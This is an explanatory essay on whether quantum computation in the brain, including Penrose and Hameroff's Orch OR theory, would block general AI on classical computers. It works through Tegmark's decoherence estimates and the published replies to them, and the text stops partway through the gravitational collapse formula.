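# Quantum Computation in the Brain and the Feasibility of General AI

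## What it would mean for a brain to compute with quantum physics

General AI, or AGI, is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Most people who forecast its arrival assume that ordinary computers can achieve it, given enough research and hardware. The quantum objection is that the brain relies on quantum processes that ordinary computers cannot match, so general AI on those computers is impossible, or at least much further off than recent progress suggests.

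Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist and Nobel laureate, is the idea's best-known proponent. His *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996) restates the argument of his earlier books that conscious understanding is not computation and that explaining it will take physics nobody has yet. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he also proposed Orch OR (orchestrated objective reduction), a theory in which quantum states produce consciousness by collapsing inside microtubules, the protein tubes of a cell's internal scaffolding. He still held that consciousness goes beyond computable physics in a 2024 conversation, which the physics foundation FQxI posted in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested in *Quantum Cognition* (2015) that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms might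 store and process quantum information in the brain. His proposal is about brain chemistry, and turning it into an argument about machines requires several more claims.

### How a neuron signals

Molecular pumps in a neuron's thin membrane push sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) out of the cell and potassium ions in, which leaves the inside about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, proteins in the membrane called ion channels open, sodium rushes in and the voltage rises sharply. Potassium then flows out and brings it back down. This change in voltage, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond.

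The spike travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to the synapses, where narrow gaps separate the neuron from others. There the change in voltage lets calcium into the cell, and the calcium causes small packets called vesicles to release chemical messengers called neurotransmitters. These diffuse across the gap and open ion channels in the next cell, changing its voltage.

Neurons pass much of their information to one another through the number and timing of their spikes. *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) cites evidence that spike times accurate to about one millisecond capture nearly all the information in a neuron's output. Finer detail mostly does not survive, because vesicles release unreliably and in varying amounts, and the trip along the axon adds jitter. The most precise timing the paper mentions is on the order of microseconds, in the barn owl's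 hearing system. A quantum process that matters to thought has to affect these signals somewhere. Standard neuron models are classical, meaning they describe the signals without any of the quantum concepts that follow.

### Superposition, entanglement and decoherence

Penrose gives a compact account of superposition. If X can happen and Y can happen, then quantum physics also allows any combination of X and Y, with complex numbers as the weights. A sodium ion could in principle be in a state that combines being inside the membrane with being outside it. The simplest system of this kind is the qubit, which has two basic states, 0 and 1, and whose general state is

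a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Someone who measures the qubit gets 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The measurement destroys the superposition.

Quantum systems are entangled when their joint state cannot be described by giving each system a state of its own. Fisher's example is a pair of nuclear spins (a spin is a magnetic property that can point up or down) in the state (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2. Suppose each spin had its own state, a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩ for one and c|↑⟩ + d|↓⟩ for the other. Their product gives |↑↓⟩ the weight ad and |↓↑⟩ the weight bc. Both weights must be nonzero to match Fisher's state, so a, b, c and d must all be nonzero. But then the product also includes |↑↑⟩ with weight ac, a term missing from Fisher's state, so the two spins cannot have separate states.

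If one of these spins turns out to be up, the other turns out to be down. A pair of gloves in two boxes behaves the same way, but measuring the spins along several different directions gives a pattern that no instructions fixed in advance could produce. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "entanglement" for correlations that ordinary shared history cannot explain.

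A quantum computer makes controlled use of both effects. A general state of n qubits has 2ⁿ weights, more than a quadrillion for 50 qubits, and one operation can change all of them at once. But a measurement returns only one result and discards the rest, as Penrose notes. A useful algorithm therefore has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel, and people know how to do this only for certain problems. The best-known is breaking a large number into its prime factors, for which Peter Shor found a fast quantum method in 1994. A superposition that occurs in a cell without such control is not a computation in this sense.

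Superpositions are also fragile. When water molecules bounce off the ion that is on both sides of the membrane, they bounce differently depending on where the ion is, so their motion becomes entangled with its position. The superposition then involves the ion and many molecules, and examining the ion alone no longer reveals it. This loss of a superposition through contact with the surroundings is called decoherence, and the coherence time is how long the superposition lasts before it happens. A single stray photon can be enough to ruin a qubit, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Spin on the Quantum Brain*. Engineers therefore go to great lengths to isolate quantum computers and cool most designs to very low temperatures, whereas brains are warm and wet.

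### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of a "quantum brain" tend to mix claims about chemistry, particular molecules and computation. Some of these claims would matter far more for AI than others.

The chemistry claim, that quantum physics underlies everything in the brain, is true but nearly uninformative, because quantum physics explains every chemical bond. Litt and colleagues compare the situation to bird flight. Feathers consist mostly of keratin, whose properties depend on how its atoms bond, but an explanation of flight needs only the wing's shape, stiffness and strength. They also compare it to computer hardware. Electrons move through a transistor according to quantum physics, but engineers design logic gates so that individual quantum events do not affect the result. The chemistry claim is therefore as true of a laptop, which is a classical computer, as it is of a brain.

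The molecule claim is that some biological molecule uses a specific quantum effect to do its job. Gassab and colleagues accept a case only if a purely classical description would get the mechanism or the predicted observations wrong. Some enzymes meet this standard because they move hydrogen nuclei by tunnelling, in which a particle gets through an energy barrier that it classically could not cross. Chemists test for tunnelling by replacing hydrogen with its heavier form, deuterium, and measuring how much the reaction slows and how that slowdown varies with temperature. In the clearest cases, no single classical barrier fits the measurements. The evidence is weaker for the magnetic compass of migrating birds, which may depend on the spins of electrons in short-lived pairs of molecules. The physics looks sound, but researchers have not settled which molecules are involved or how the chemical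 change reaches the bird's nerves. In photosynthesis, spectroscopists have recorded oscillating signals that look like quantum coherence, but molecular vibrations can produce similar signals.

Even firm evidence that a biological molecule relies on quantum effects would not show that the brain uses quantum physics to process information. A bird with a quantum compass has an unusual sensor, but the sensor's signals presumably still reach the rest of the brain as spikes.

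Only the claim that the brain computes with quantum physics threatens general AI. In its moderate form, the claim is that the brain controls superpositions and entanglement and uses them to process information, as a quantum computer does. In its strong form, the claim is that the brain does something uncomputable, which no ordinary computer could work out with any amount of time and memory. Uncomputable problems exist in mathematics. For example, no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will eventually stop. Penrose holds the strong form. He distinguishes it from the moderate one because quantum computers can't compute anything uncomputable either, and in his view the brain "isn't exactly a quantum computer." He thinks the uncomputable step happens when a quantum state turns into a definite classical outcome, and he expects that explaining this step will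 require a new theory.

The term "quantum cognition" is also confusing. Some psychologists use the mathematics of quantum probability to model human judgment, such as how answers change with the order of the questions. Researchers often call this work "quantum cognition", which Fisher also chose as a title, but the psychologists' models imply nothing about quantum states in the brain. Gassab and colleagues warn against treating the success of such a model as evidence of a physical mechanism.

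### The five links

The quantum objection needs the computation claim and more besides. Laid out in full, it is a chain:

1. A suitable quantum state forms in neurons.
2. The state lasts long enough for neurons to make use of it.
3. The state changes spiking.
4. The change does work that general intelligence needs.
5. Classical machines cannot do that work by another route at feasible cost.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Fisher began with a list of requirements that covers links 1 to 3. The brain would need a common element that can serve as a qubit, a way of moving the qubits around and into neurons, a molecule that stores them, a process that entangles them, and a chemical reaction that reads them out and thereby affects firing. Fisher conceded that these requirements seem impossible to meet at first sight, and he tried to find the one set of ions and molecules that might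 meet them all.

Link 2 has drawn the most attention from physicists, since Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, calculated coherence times at least ten billion times shorter than the milliseconds on which neurons work. Link 3 is hard to satisfy together with link 2, because a state lasts when it barely interacts with its surroundings, and such a state has little means of influencing a neuron. Nuclear spins are the clearest example. Fisher picked them for their isolation, then had to find a reaction whose outcome depends on them and which releases enough calcium to affect a synapse. The influence would also have to end in something classical. Koch and Hepp (2006), in *Quantum mechanics in the brain*, point out that spikes and synaptic transmission each involve thousands of ions or messenger molecules, and conclude that a neuron at any given moment either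 spikes or does not, and is never in a superposition of the two.

If links 1 to 3 held, the quantum process would be functionally relevant, meaning it would change what neurons signal, beyond its part in ordinary chemistry. That would still fall well short of link 4. The opening of a single ion channel is a quantum event that can tip a neuron over its threshold, but Litt and colleagues class such effects as noise that the brain has to tolerate. A quantum effect could also be useful but have little to do with intelligence, for example if it adjusted sleep or mood.

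Link 5 gets the least discussion, and the objection seems to assume the most there. A machine does not have to work the way a brain does. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters by searching through far more positions than any person could consider. A quantum method that is faster in theory can also be slower in practice. Litt and colleagues give the example of a method that takes 9,000 × n⁷ steps on a problem of size n, against a rival that takes 2ⁿ. The first is vastly faster for very large problems but slower for every size from 2 to 53. They add that there is no evidence of brains performing feats like fast factoring, which would at least hint at quantum computation.

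In Penrose's strong form, thinking includes an uncomputable step. If so, no classical machine can reproduce that step, however powerful it is, which establishes much of link 5. But link 1 then requires a physical process outside known physics. Link 5 also remains incomplete, since a machine might match what people achieve in practice without reproducing how they do it.

The objection needs every link to hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable link. Evidence for one link also does little to support the others. For example, finding a long-lived quantum state in brain tissue would strengthen the case for links 1 and 2 but not for links 4 and 5.

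### Consciousness and intelligence

Link 4 concerns intelligence, while much of the writing on quantum brains concerns consciousness. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014), for example, presents Orch OR as an account of what consciousness depends on. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness is mostly about being. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and general anaesthesia takes this away. Researchers define general AI by what it can do, so a machine could qualify without feeling anything.

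The difference matters most when a computer simulates a brain. Seth observes that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and argues that a simulated brain would likewise have no experiences unless consciousness is a form of computation. This argument does not extend to ability, because a valid proof is still valid when a simulated mathematician produces it.

One can therefore doubt that machines will be conscious and still expect general AI. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, hold that AI on silicon chips is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it gets. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort fourteen objections to conscious digital machines. They file "consciousness requires some uncomputable ability" under what a system can do, and "quantum properties determine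 consciousness" under what it physically consists of. If correct, an objection about abilities would count against general AI, but one about physical make-up might not, because a machine without the required physical properties could still give all the same answers. Campero and colleagues also separate arguments that digital consciousness is improbable from arguments that it is impossible. The quantum objection needs a similar distinction, since "much delayed" and "impossible" require very different evidence.

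The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming disputes such a clean split in *Unconscious by default?* (2026), a reply to Seth and colleagues. He objects that they define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions of any kind, that no measurable ability could ever count as evidence of consciousness. Research on people ties consciousness to particular functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and these leave traces in behaviour. Fleming argues that whether such functions need biological detail is a question for experiment, and that it would be arbitrary to suppose that consciousness might depend on biology while planning or imagination could not.

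Penrose needs a connection of this kind. His theory bears on general AI only because he thinks conscious understanding lets people do things, above all in mathematics, that computation cannot. He also grants that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does. If consciousness affects what people can work out, it has to affect their neurons' spikes, and every difficulty with links 1 to 3 applies to it. Otherwise, a quantum theory of consciousness could be correct and general AI could still be built on ordinary computers.

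## How quickly brain tissue destroys quantum states

A quantum state can help a neuron only if it lasts long enough for the neuron to use it (link 2 of the chain). Until 2000, physicists mostly had conjectures about how long such states last in the brain. Heinz-Dieter Zeh, Wojciech Zurek and Stephen Hawking expected contact with the surroundings to destroy large superpositions there very quickly, while Henry Stapp thought the contact might be weak enough to ignore for some neural processes. In 2000, Tegmark calculated the coherence times and compared them with the 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds that neural processes take.

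Tegmark's calculation depends on the difference between losing energy and losing a superposition. A system can keep its energy for a long time and still lose its superpositions almost at once. Friction slows a tiny grain moving through a jar of water gradually, because each water molecule carries off only a small fraction of its momentum. But if the grain were in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first molecule to hit it would end the superposition. Tegmark suspects that some proponents of quantum states in the brain overlooked this difference.

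### A neuron that fires and rests at once

Suppose a neuron is in a superposition of firing and resting. Firing lets sodium ions rush into the axon, so those ions are in a superposition of being outside the membrane and inside it. To count them, Tegmark works out how much charge has to cross the membrane to change its voltage, and divides by the charge of one ion:

N = π d L f ε₀ (U₁ − U₀) / (q h)

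Here d = 10 micrometres and L = 10 centimetres are the axon's diameter and length, f = 0.001 is the uninsulated fraction of its surface, and h = 8 nanometres is the membrane's thickness. The voltages at rest and during a spike are U₀ = −0.07 and U₁ = +0.03 volts, q is the charge of an ion, and ε₀ is the electric constant. These values give about two million ions, but Tegmark uses the round figure of one million. Each ion is in two places roughly 10 nanometres apart.

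Collisions then destroy the superposition. A particle that bounces off an ion pins down the ion's position to within about the particle's own de Broglie wavelength, a measure of how far its quantum wave spreads:

λ = 2πħ / √(3mkT) ≈ 0.03 nanometres

This is the value for a sodium ion or a water molecule at body temperature, where m is the particle's mass, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The ion's two places are about 300 times farther apart than that, so a single collision is enough. If each ion undergoes Λ collisions per second, its superposition fades as e^(−Λt). The neuron's superposition fades N times faster, because it ends as soon as anything hits any one of the N ions. The coherence time is therefore

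τ = 1 / (NΛ)

The collision rate Λ is the density of the surrounding particles, times their speed, times each ion's target area. Other ions deflect a sodium ion more strongly than water molecules do, but water molecules are far more numerous. Tegmark estimates that both rates are near 10¹⁴ collisions per second for each ion, so a superposition of a million ions would lose coherence in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Ions that never collide with the sodium also matter, because the electrical force between them and the sodium depends on which side of the membrane the sodium is on. That effect alone would end the superposition in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

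| Superposition | What disturbs it | Coherence time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and resting | Collisions with ions | 10⁻²⁰ s |
| Neuron firing and resting | Collisions with water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ s |
| Neuron firing and resting | Pull of nearby ions | 10⁻¹⁹ s |
| Microtubule excitation in two places | Pull of the nearest outside ion | 10⁻¹³ s |

Even the longest of the neuron figures is sixteen orders of magnitude shorter than a millisecond. These are rough estimates, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. If only one sodium ion crossed the membrane, the time would still be about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Tegmark also left out several effects that would shorten the times, such as the potassium ions that flow out after the sodium flows in. He seems to have understated the density of ions too. The sodium and potassium concentrations he quotes for the inside of an axon add up to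 149 millimoles per litre, which is about 0.27% of the concentration of water, not the 0.027% he gives.

Nobody in the dispute now defends superpositions of this kind. In 2002, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński defended Orch OR against Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, but they agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and resting, and said that no quantum model of the brain at the time, including theirs, relied on such superpositions. They disputed the last row of the table instead.

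### An excitation on a microtubule

A microtubule is a tube about 24 nanometres across, with a wall of 13 parallel filaments. Each filament is a string of tubulin dimers, which are pairs of nearly identical proteins. A dimer can switch between two shapes that differ in their electric dipole, the separation between positive and negative charge. An earlier classical model described a "kink" that travels along the tube, with the dipoles pointing one way ahead of it and the other way behind it. Tegmark asked how long such a kink could stay in two places at once.

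He first needed its charge. The model puts 18 calcium ions on each of the 13 filaments, and each ion carries two units of charge, which makes 468. Because the dipoles reverse across the kink, the total doubles to about 940. The coherence time is then

τ ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s)

where a is the distance to the nearest ion outside the tube, s is the distance between the kink's two places, and N is the number of charges. The term √(mkT) is the typical spread in the ion's momentum at temperature T. The kink pulls on the ion slightly differently from each of its two places, so the ion gradually picks up two different momenta. Once these differ by more than the spread, the ion's motion reveals where the kink is, and the superposition is gone.

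Tegmark set both a and s to about the width of the tube, 24 nanometres, and N to 1,000. The formula gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, which he rounds to 10⁻¹³. He counted only the nearest ion, although about a thousand others are not much farther away. He also ignored collisions with water, because some theorists think the water around microtubules is ordered and is part of the quantum state. A kink needs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short microtubule, which is millions of times longer than its superposition would last by this estimate.

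### The reply on behalf of Orch OR

Hagan and colleagues first object that Tegmark tested a model nobody holds. Orch OR puts individual tubulin proteins into a superposition of two shapes, whereas Tegmark modelled a travelling kink in two places at once. They then keep the structure of Tegmark's formula and replace its inputs.

The biggest change is to the separation s. Hagan and colleagues take it to be the width of an atomic nucleus, a few femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), which is about ten million times smaller than Tegmark's 24 nanometres. The coherence time is inversely proportional to s, so this change alone lengthens it by the same factor.

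Next, they replace the kink's charge with a dipole. Ions of opposite charge gather around any exposed charge in a cell and cancel its pull beyond about a nanometre, so what remains at a distance is mostly the pull of the dipole. The formula becomes

τ ≈ 4πε₀ ε a⁴ √(mkT) / (3 q p s)

leaving out a factor for the angles involved, which they take to be about one. For the dipole p they use 337 debye, the part that points along the tube, out of a total of 1,714 debye. (The debye is the usual unit for molecular dipoles, and a water molecule has 1.85.) They reduce the distance a to 14 nanometres, measured from the centre of the tube, which shortens the time.

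The new symbol ε is the dielectric constant, the factor by which a material weakens electrical forces. Tegmark in effect used 1, the value for empty space. The constant can reach about 80 in water, and Hagan and colleagues chose a cautious value of 10. With all three changes, the coherence time rises to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They point out that a coherence time this long would also undermine Tegmark's derivation, which assumes that the superposition decays long before the kink has moved.

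That is still short of the milliseconds or more that Orch OR needs, and the last step is meant to close the gap. Cells contain actin, a protein that can form a gel around microtubules. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the gel and the microtubules order the water between them, and that this keeps disturbances out of a zone as wide as a bundle of microtubules, hundreds of nanometres across. The time grows as the fourth power of a, so moving the nearest disturbing ion from 14 to 100 nanometres away lengthens it about 2,600 times. They estimate a time of 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds. In their scheme, the gel isolates the microtubules during the quantum computation, then liquefies to let signals in and out.

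They also compare microtubules with lasers, which stay coherent at room temperature because a power source feeds in energy faster than the surroundings disrupt the light. In a microtubule, the energy might come from GTP, a fuel molecule that binds to tubulin. But they give no rate for this process, and energy alone may not be enough because, as with the grain in water, the surroundings can end a superposition while taking almost none of the system's energy.

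### How far apart the two shapes are

Most of the reply by Hagan and colleagues depends on measuring the separation between a tubulin protein's two simultaneous shapes in femtometres. Hameroff and Penrose had considered three possible separations. The whole protein might shift by a tenth of its radius, each atomic nucleus might shift by its own width, or each proton and neutron might shift by its own width. Hagan and colleagues chose the nuclei because this gives the largest gravitational energy, which sets the speed of collapse in Penrose's theory. But the ions outside a microtubule respond to electric charge, and gravitational energy does not affect how strongly they respond.

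The effect of the ions depends on how far the charges in the protein move. Mershin, Kolomenski and colleagues, in *Tubulin dipole moment, dielectric constant and quantum behavior*, give each half of the dimer a radius of about 2.6 nanometres. A tenth of that is 0.26 nanometres, roughly a hundred thousand times the separation in the reply. Using this distance in Hagan and colleagues' formula cuts the coherence time from 10⁻⁵–10⁻⁴ seconds to 10⁻¹⁰–10⁻⁹ seconds.

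Mershin and colleagues, who are open to quantum effects in tubulin, note a second difficulty, which is that the protein's dipole probably changes when its shape does. The reply's formula describes one unchanging dipole in two nearly identical positions. If the two shapes have different dipoles, they pull differently on outside ions even when the protein has not moved, and the superposition again fades sooner than the formula implies. Hagan and colleagues would need two shapes that differ enough to process information but have their charges in almost exactly the same places.

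### The objection about temperature

Hagan and colleagues also objected to the physics behind the formula. It makes coherence time proportional to √(mkT), so the time shrinks as the brain gets colder and reaches zero at absolute zero. In practice, cooling has the opposite effect, which is why engineers cool quantum computers to make their states last. They argued that if the formula were right, no quantum state could survive at any temperature.

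Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), explained why Tegmark's formula wrongly gives shorter coherence times at lower temperatures. His derivation treats an ion outside the microtubule as a small blob whose position is uncertain by ħ/√(mkT), the least that quantum physics allows at a given temperature. The formula works only while this blob is much smaller than the ion's distance from the microtubule. Cooling enlarges the blob, and once it is larger than that distance, a different formula applies, in which the coherence time is proportional to 1/T and so rises with cooling.

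At body temperature the blob is about 0.008 nanometres wide, compared with a distance of 14 nanometres or more. The two become equal only at around a ten-thousandth of a degree above absolute zero, so the objection doesn't apply to a living brain. The same is true of Hagan and colleagues' own formula, which depends on temperature in the same way.

Rosa and Faber's own estimates are less convincing. Their table gives 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule disturbed through its charge and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for one disturbed through its dipole, but their text gives 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for the dipole. Applying the dipole formula to their listed inputs, while keeping Tegmark's separation of 24 nanometres, yields a coherence time of a few times 10⁻¹¹ seconds, which is closer to the figure in the text and still far below a microsecond.

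They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence. Unlike Tegmark, they do not reject every quantum account of the brain. They suggest that coherent states might build up in flashes, each ended by decoherence, whereas in Penrose's account gravity ends them. To sustain the flashes, they appeal to a mechanism proposed by the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, in which added energy makes many molecules vibrate in step. They leave the details to later papers.

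### Estimates that differ by twelve orders of magnitude

Other physicists sympathetic to quantum effects in microtubules have estimated coherence times in between. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, get about 10⁻⁶ seconds without adopting Orch OR. They model the inside of the tube as a cavity in which ordered water interacts strongly with the tubulin wall and shields it from the ions outside. That coherence time would be long enough for a signal to cross a microtubule a thousandth of a millimetre long, which by their figures takes about 10⁻⁸ seconds, but it is a thousand times shorter than a spike.

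Mavromatos and colleagues also report an estimate of the decoherence time without the cavity. In 2019, Xiang, Tang and Xin modelled the fluid around a single tubulin dimer as a sea of mobile charges and found a decoherence time of 1 to 100 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds). The upper end matches Tegmark's figure for microtubules, although he considered a different superposition and modelled the surroundings differently. Mavromatos and colleagues grant that coherence this brief could link only neighbouring dimers, and that their proposal needs the cavity. Mavromatos had conceded in *Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Cell Microtubules* (2010) that decoherence from the surroundings cannot be ignored, even in living cells.

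| Estimate for microtubules | Coherence time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang, Tang and Xin, as Mavromatos and colleagues report it | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ s | One dimer among mobile charges |
| Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ s | Kink in two places 24 nm apart |
| Rosa and Faber, charge | 10⁻⁹ s | Pull between microtubule and ion |
| Mavromatos and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ s | Ordered water that acts as a shield |
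| Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | Nuclei a few femtometres apart |
| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | No disturbance within about 100 nm |

Kopel (2026) observes in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* that Tegmark's figure and the longest one from the reply differ by twelve orders of magnitude because the method's result depends on disputed inputs. Some of those inputs are more uncertain than others.

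Some of the inputs to the formula for how quickly quantum states decay have been measured. Biologists know the voltages, the ion concentrations and the dimensions of membranes and microtubules well. Electron crystallographers have mapped the structure of tubulin to a resolution of about 0.37 nanometres. Mershin and colleagues measured how tubulin bends light and derived a dielectric constant of 8.4 for the protein. That value applies to the protein at the frequency of light, but the formula needs the dielectric constant of the surrounding fluid at much lower frequencies.

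The dipole value comes from computer simulation. Mershin and colleagues obtained 1,740 debye, close to the 1,714 in the reply. Both simulations leave out the protein's flexible tail, which carries much of its charge. Mershin and colleagues' structure also comes from flat sheets of tubulin grown with zinc, not from microtubules in a cell. Laboratory work described in *Towards Experimental Tests of Quantum Effects in Cytoskeletal Proteins* has yielded only order-of-magnitude values for the dipole. Even so, a fivefold error in the dipole changes the coherence time only fivefold, and raising the dielectric constant from 10 to 80 lengthens it only eightfold.

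Nobody has measured the two quantities that decide the matter, the separation between the superposed shapes and the size of the undisturbed zone. For the zone, Hagan and colleagues cite neutron experiments that found several layers of ordered water on the surfaces of the cell's scaffolding. A layer of water is about 0.3 nanometres thick, so several layers come to a few nanometres at most. Their reply requires a hundred nanometres, and the ordered water must also keep out ions. To test their proposed cavity, Mavromatos and colleagues suggest looking for a characteristic splitting in the light that a microtubule absorbs, and passing entangled light through a metal film coated with tubulin to see whether the entanglement survives. They note that no experiment has yet documented the transfer of entanglement into the protein.

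Kopel suggests replacing coherence times with a count of how many rounds of contact with its surroundings a system can undergo before it can no longer be entangled with anything else. For a simple kind of collision that does one ten-thousandth of the maximum damage, Kopel lists about 17,600 to 79,600 rounds, depending on the surroundings.

Kopel takes no position on the brain, but the result is easy to convert back to seconds. A particle that collides as often as Tegmark's sodium ions, about 10¹⁴ times a second, would reach even the larger number in under a nanosecond. For its quantum state to last a millisecond, each collision could do only 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ of the maximum damage. An advantage of Kopel's approach is that a proposal must specify what its quantum state interacts with, how strongly and how often. No one has measured all three for any microtubule theory.

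### Surroundings with a memory

Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, takes another route to longer times. Dewan says that Tegmark assumed surroundings without memory, in which each random push on the system is independent of the one before. In a real fluid, a push persists for a short while, the memory time. Coherence then falls off slowly at first, in proportion to the square of the elapsed time. For a common model of such surroundings, Dewan derives

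τ = √(τ_T × τ_c)

where τ_T is Tegmark's coherence time and τ_c is the memory time. Dewan infers that Tegmark's result cannot exclude quantum effects in microtubules if the memory there is much longer than in ordinary water.

The formula does not help much. Dewan cites memory times of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds for water but gives no figure for microtubules, supposing only that their memory time might be several orders of magnitude longer. If it is 10⁻⁹ seconds, at least ten thousand times longer than in water, then with Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds the formula gives √(10⁻²²), or 10⁻¹¹ seconds. Reaching a millisecond would require a memory time of 10⁷ seconds, so the random pushes from the surrounding fluid would have to stay correlated for almost four months.

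The formula also predicts instantaneous decoherence as the memory time shrinks to zero, because the square root of τ_T × τ_c shrinks to zero too. Dewan states that it returns Tegmark's value in that limit. The square root comes from an approximation that holds only for times much shorter than the memory time, so it cannot apply when there is no memory. Dewan's full equation gives a sensible result in that limit, half of Tegmark's time. The mistake also affects Dewan's claim that the formula reduces to Tegmark's result for neurons. With τ_T = 10⁻²⁰ seconds and τ_c = 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, it gives 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, which is a thousand times longer than Tegmark's figure but still far too short for quantum computation.

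More importantly, Tegmark's microtubule calculation already accounts for surroundings with memory. The outside ion stays near one spot and pulls in the same way throughout, and the superposition fades as e^(−t²/2τ²), which depends on the square of the time. Dewan's correction therefore does not change the estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds. Dewan's criticism does apply to the neuron calculation, where Tegmark treated collisions as independent events.

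### When a protected state meets a neuron

Tegmark's last argument does not depend on any of these estimates. He supposes that some part of the brain holds a long-lived quantum state through an undiscovered process. If different conscious perceptions correspond to different patterns of firing, as most neuroscientists believe, the state has to influence firing to affect perception. Once it does, the neurons behave differently for each alternative in the superposition, and the ions and water around them soon do too. The long-lived state then decoheres along with the neurons. Tegmark concludes that consciousness cannot be quantum in nature, and that a simulation of the brain needs at most a random number generator to stand in for quantum effects.

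Henry Stapp accepts much of this. In a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, he grants that decoherence destroys the large-scale quantum effects that quantum computation uses. He defends a theory in which a person's thoughts influence the brain through other quantum effects, and he designed it so that decoherence would not destroy them. His theory does not treat the brain as a quantum computer.

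Tegmark's argument does not exclude a quantum process that works in isolation and gives the neurons a definite result at the end. Quantum computers work this way, since measuring the answer destroys the superposition only after the calculation ends. Hagan and colleagues' cycle of gel and liquid is meant to work the same way, as is Fisher's proposal, which uses nuclear spins that escape most of the disturbances in Tegmark's table.

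## Penrose and Hameroff's theory of collapse in microtubules

Orch OR is the best-known proposal for a quantum process that runs in isolation and then gives neurons a definite result. Hameroff and Penrose place the process in the cell body and dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, because a neuron adds up its inputs there before it spikes. They also point out that anaesthetics remove consciousness while hardly affecting how axons carry spikes. The microtubules in dendrites are stable and cross-linked into networks, unlike the continuous ones in axons.

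### From tubulin to spike

In Orch OR, each tubulin has two states, which serve as 0 and 1. Calcium entering at a synapse activates an enzyme that can attach phosphate groups to tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose suggest this writes information onto the microtubule. Neighbouring tubulins then interact through their dipoles, so patterns of 0s and 1s move along the tube. Hameroff worked on a classical version of this idea in the 1980s. The quantum version adds that a tubulin can be in a superposition of both states and that many tubulins can become entangled.

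The entangled state has to spread between neurons, because a single experience draws on neurons in many parts of the brain. Hameroff and Penrose propose that it passes through gap junctions, small channels connecting the insides of neighbouring cells. They cite evidence that gap junctions help keep neurons' voltages in step at 30 to 90 cycles per second, a rhythm that often accompanies consciousness. Ordinary electrical contact would explain this synchrony, and in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose listed quantum tunnelling through gap junctions as untested.

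The state must also stay isolated until it collapses by itself. In Penrose's view, a superposition entangled with its surroundings still collapses through gravity, but the random motion of the surroundings determines the outcome. Only an isolated state allows the non-computable influence that Penrose proposes for other reasons. The isolated phases must therefore alternate with classical ones, perhaps 40 times a second.

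When the collapse occurs, every tubulin ends up in one definite state. Hameroff and Penrose identify this event with a moment of experience, and they suppose that the resulting pattern influences whether the neuron fires. In support, they cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals, in which the voltage that triggered a spike varied more than the standard neuron model predicts. The recordings suggest that the model leaves something out, but the missing factor could be ordinary cell chemistry. Hameroff and Penrose do not work out how a pattern of tubulin states would shift the firing threshold.

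Wiest and Puniani (2025) defend the theory in *Conscious active inference II* but grant that it still has to establish several doubtful points. A large quantum state must exist in microtubules at body temperature and span many neurons. Electrical activity in the membrane must be able to set this state, which must in turn be able to affect the membrane.

### The collapse rule

Standard quantum physics has one rule for how a superposition evolves and another for how a measurement turns it into a single outcome, but no agreed account of when the second rule takes over. Penrose's answer is gravity. Mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once would produce two different curvatures at once. He argues that such a state is unstable and decays at random, as a radioactive atom does, after an average time

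τ ≈ ħ/E

Here E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object in two places, E is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier reached a similar formula in a different way. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a single isolated electron's superposition could last for thousands of years, while a cat's would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

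For tubulin, they suppose that each atomic nucleus is in two places about 2.5 femtometres apart, roughly its own size. For one carbon nucleus the energy is then

E ≈ Gm²/a ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷ joules

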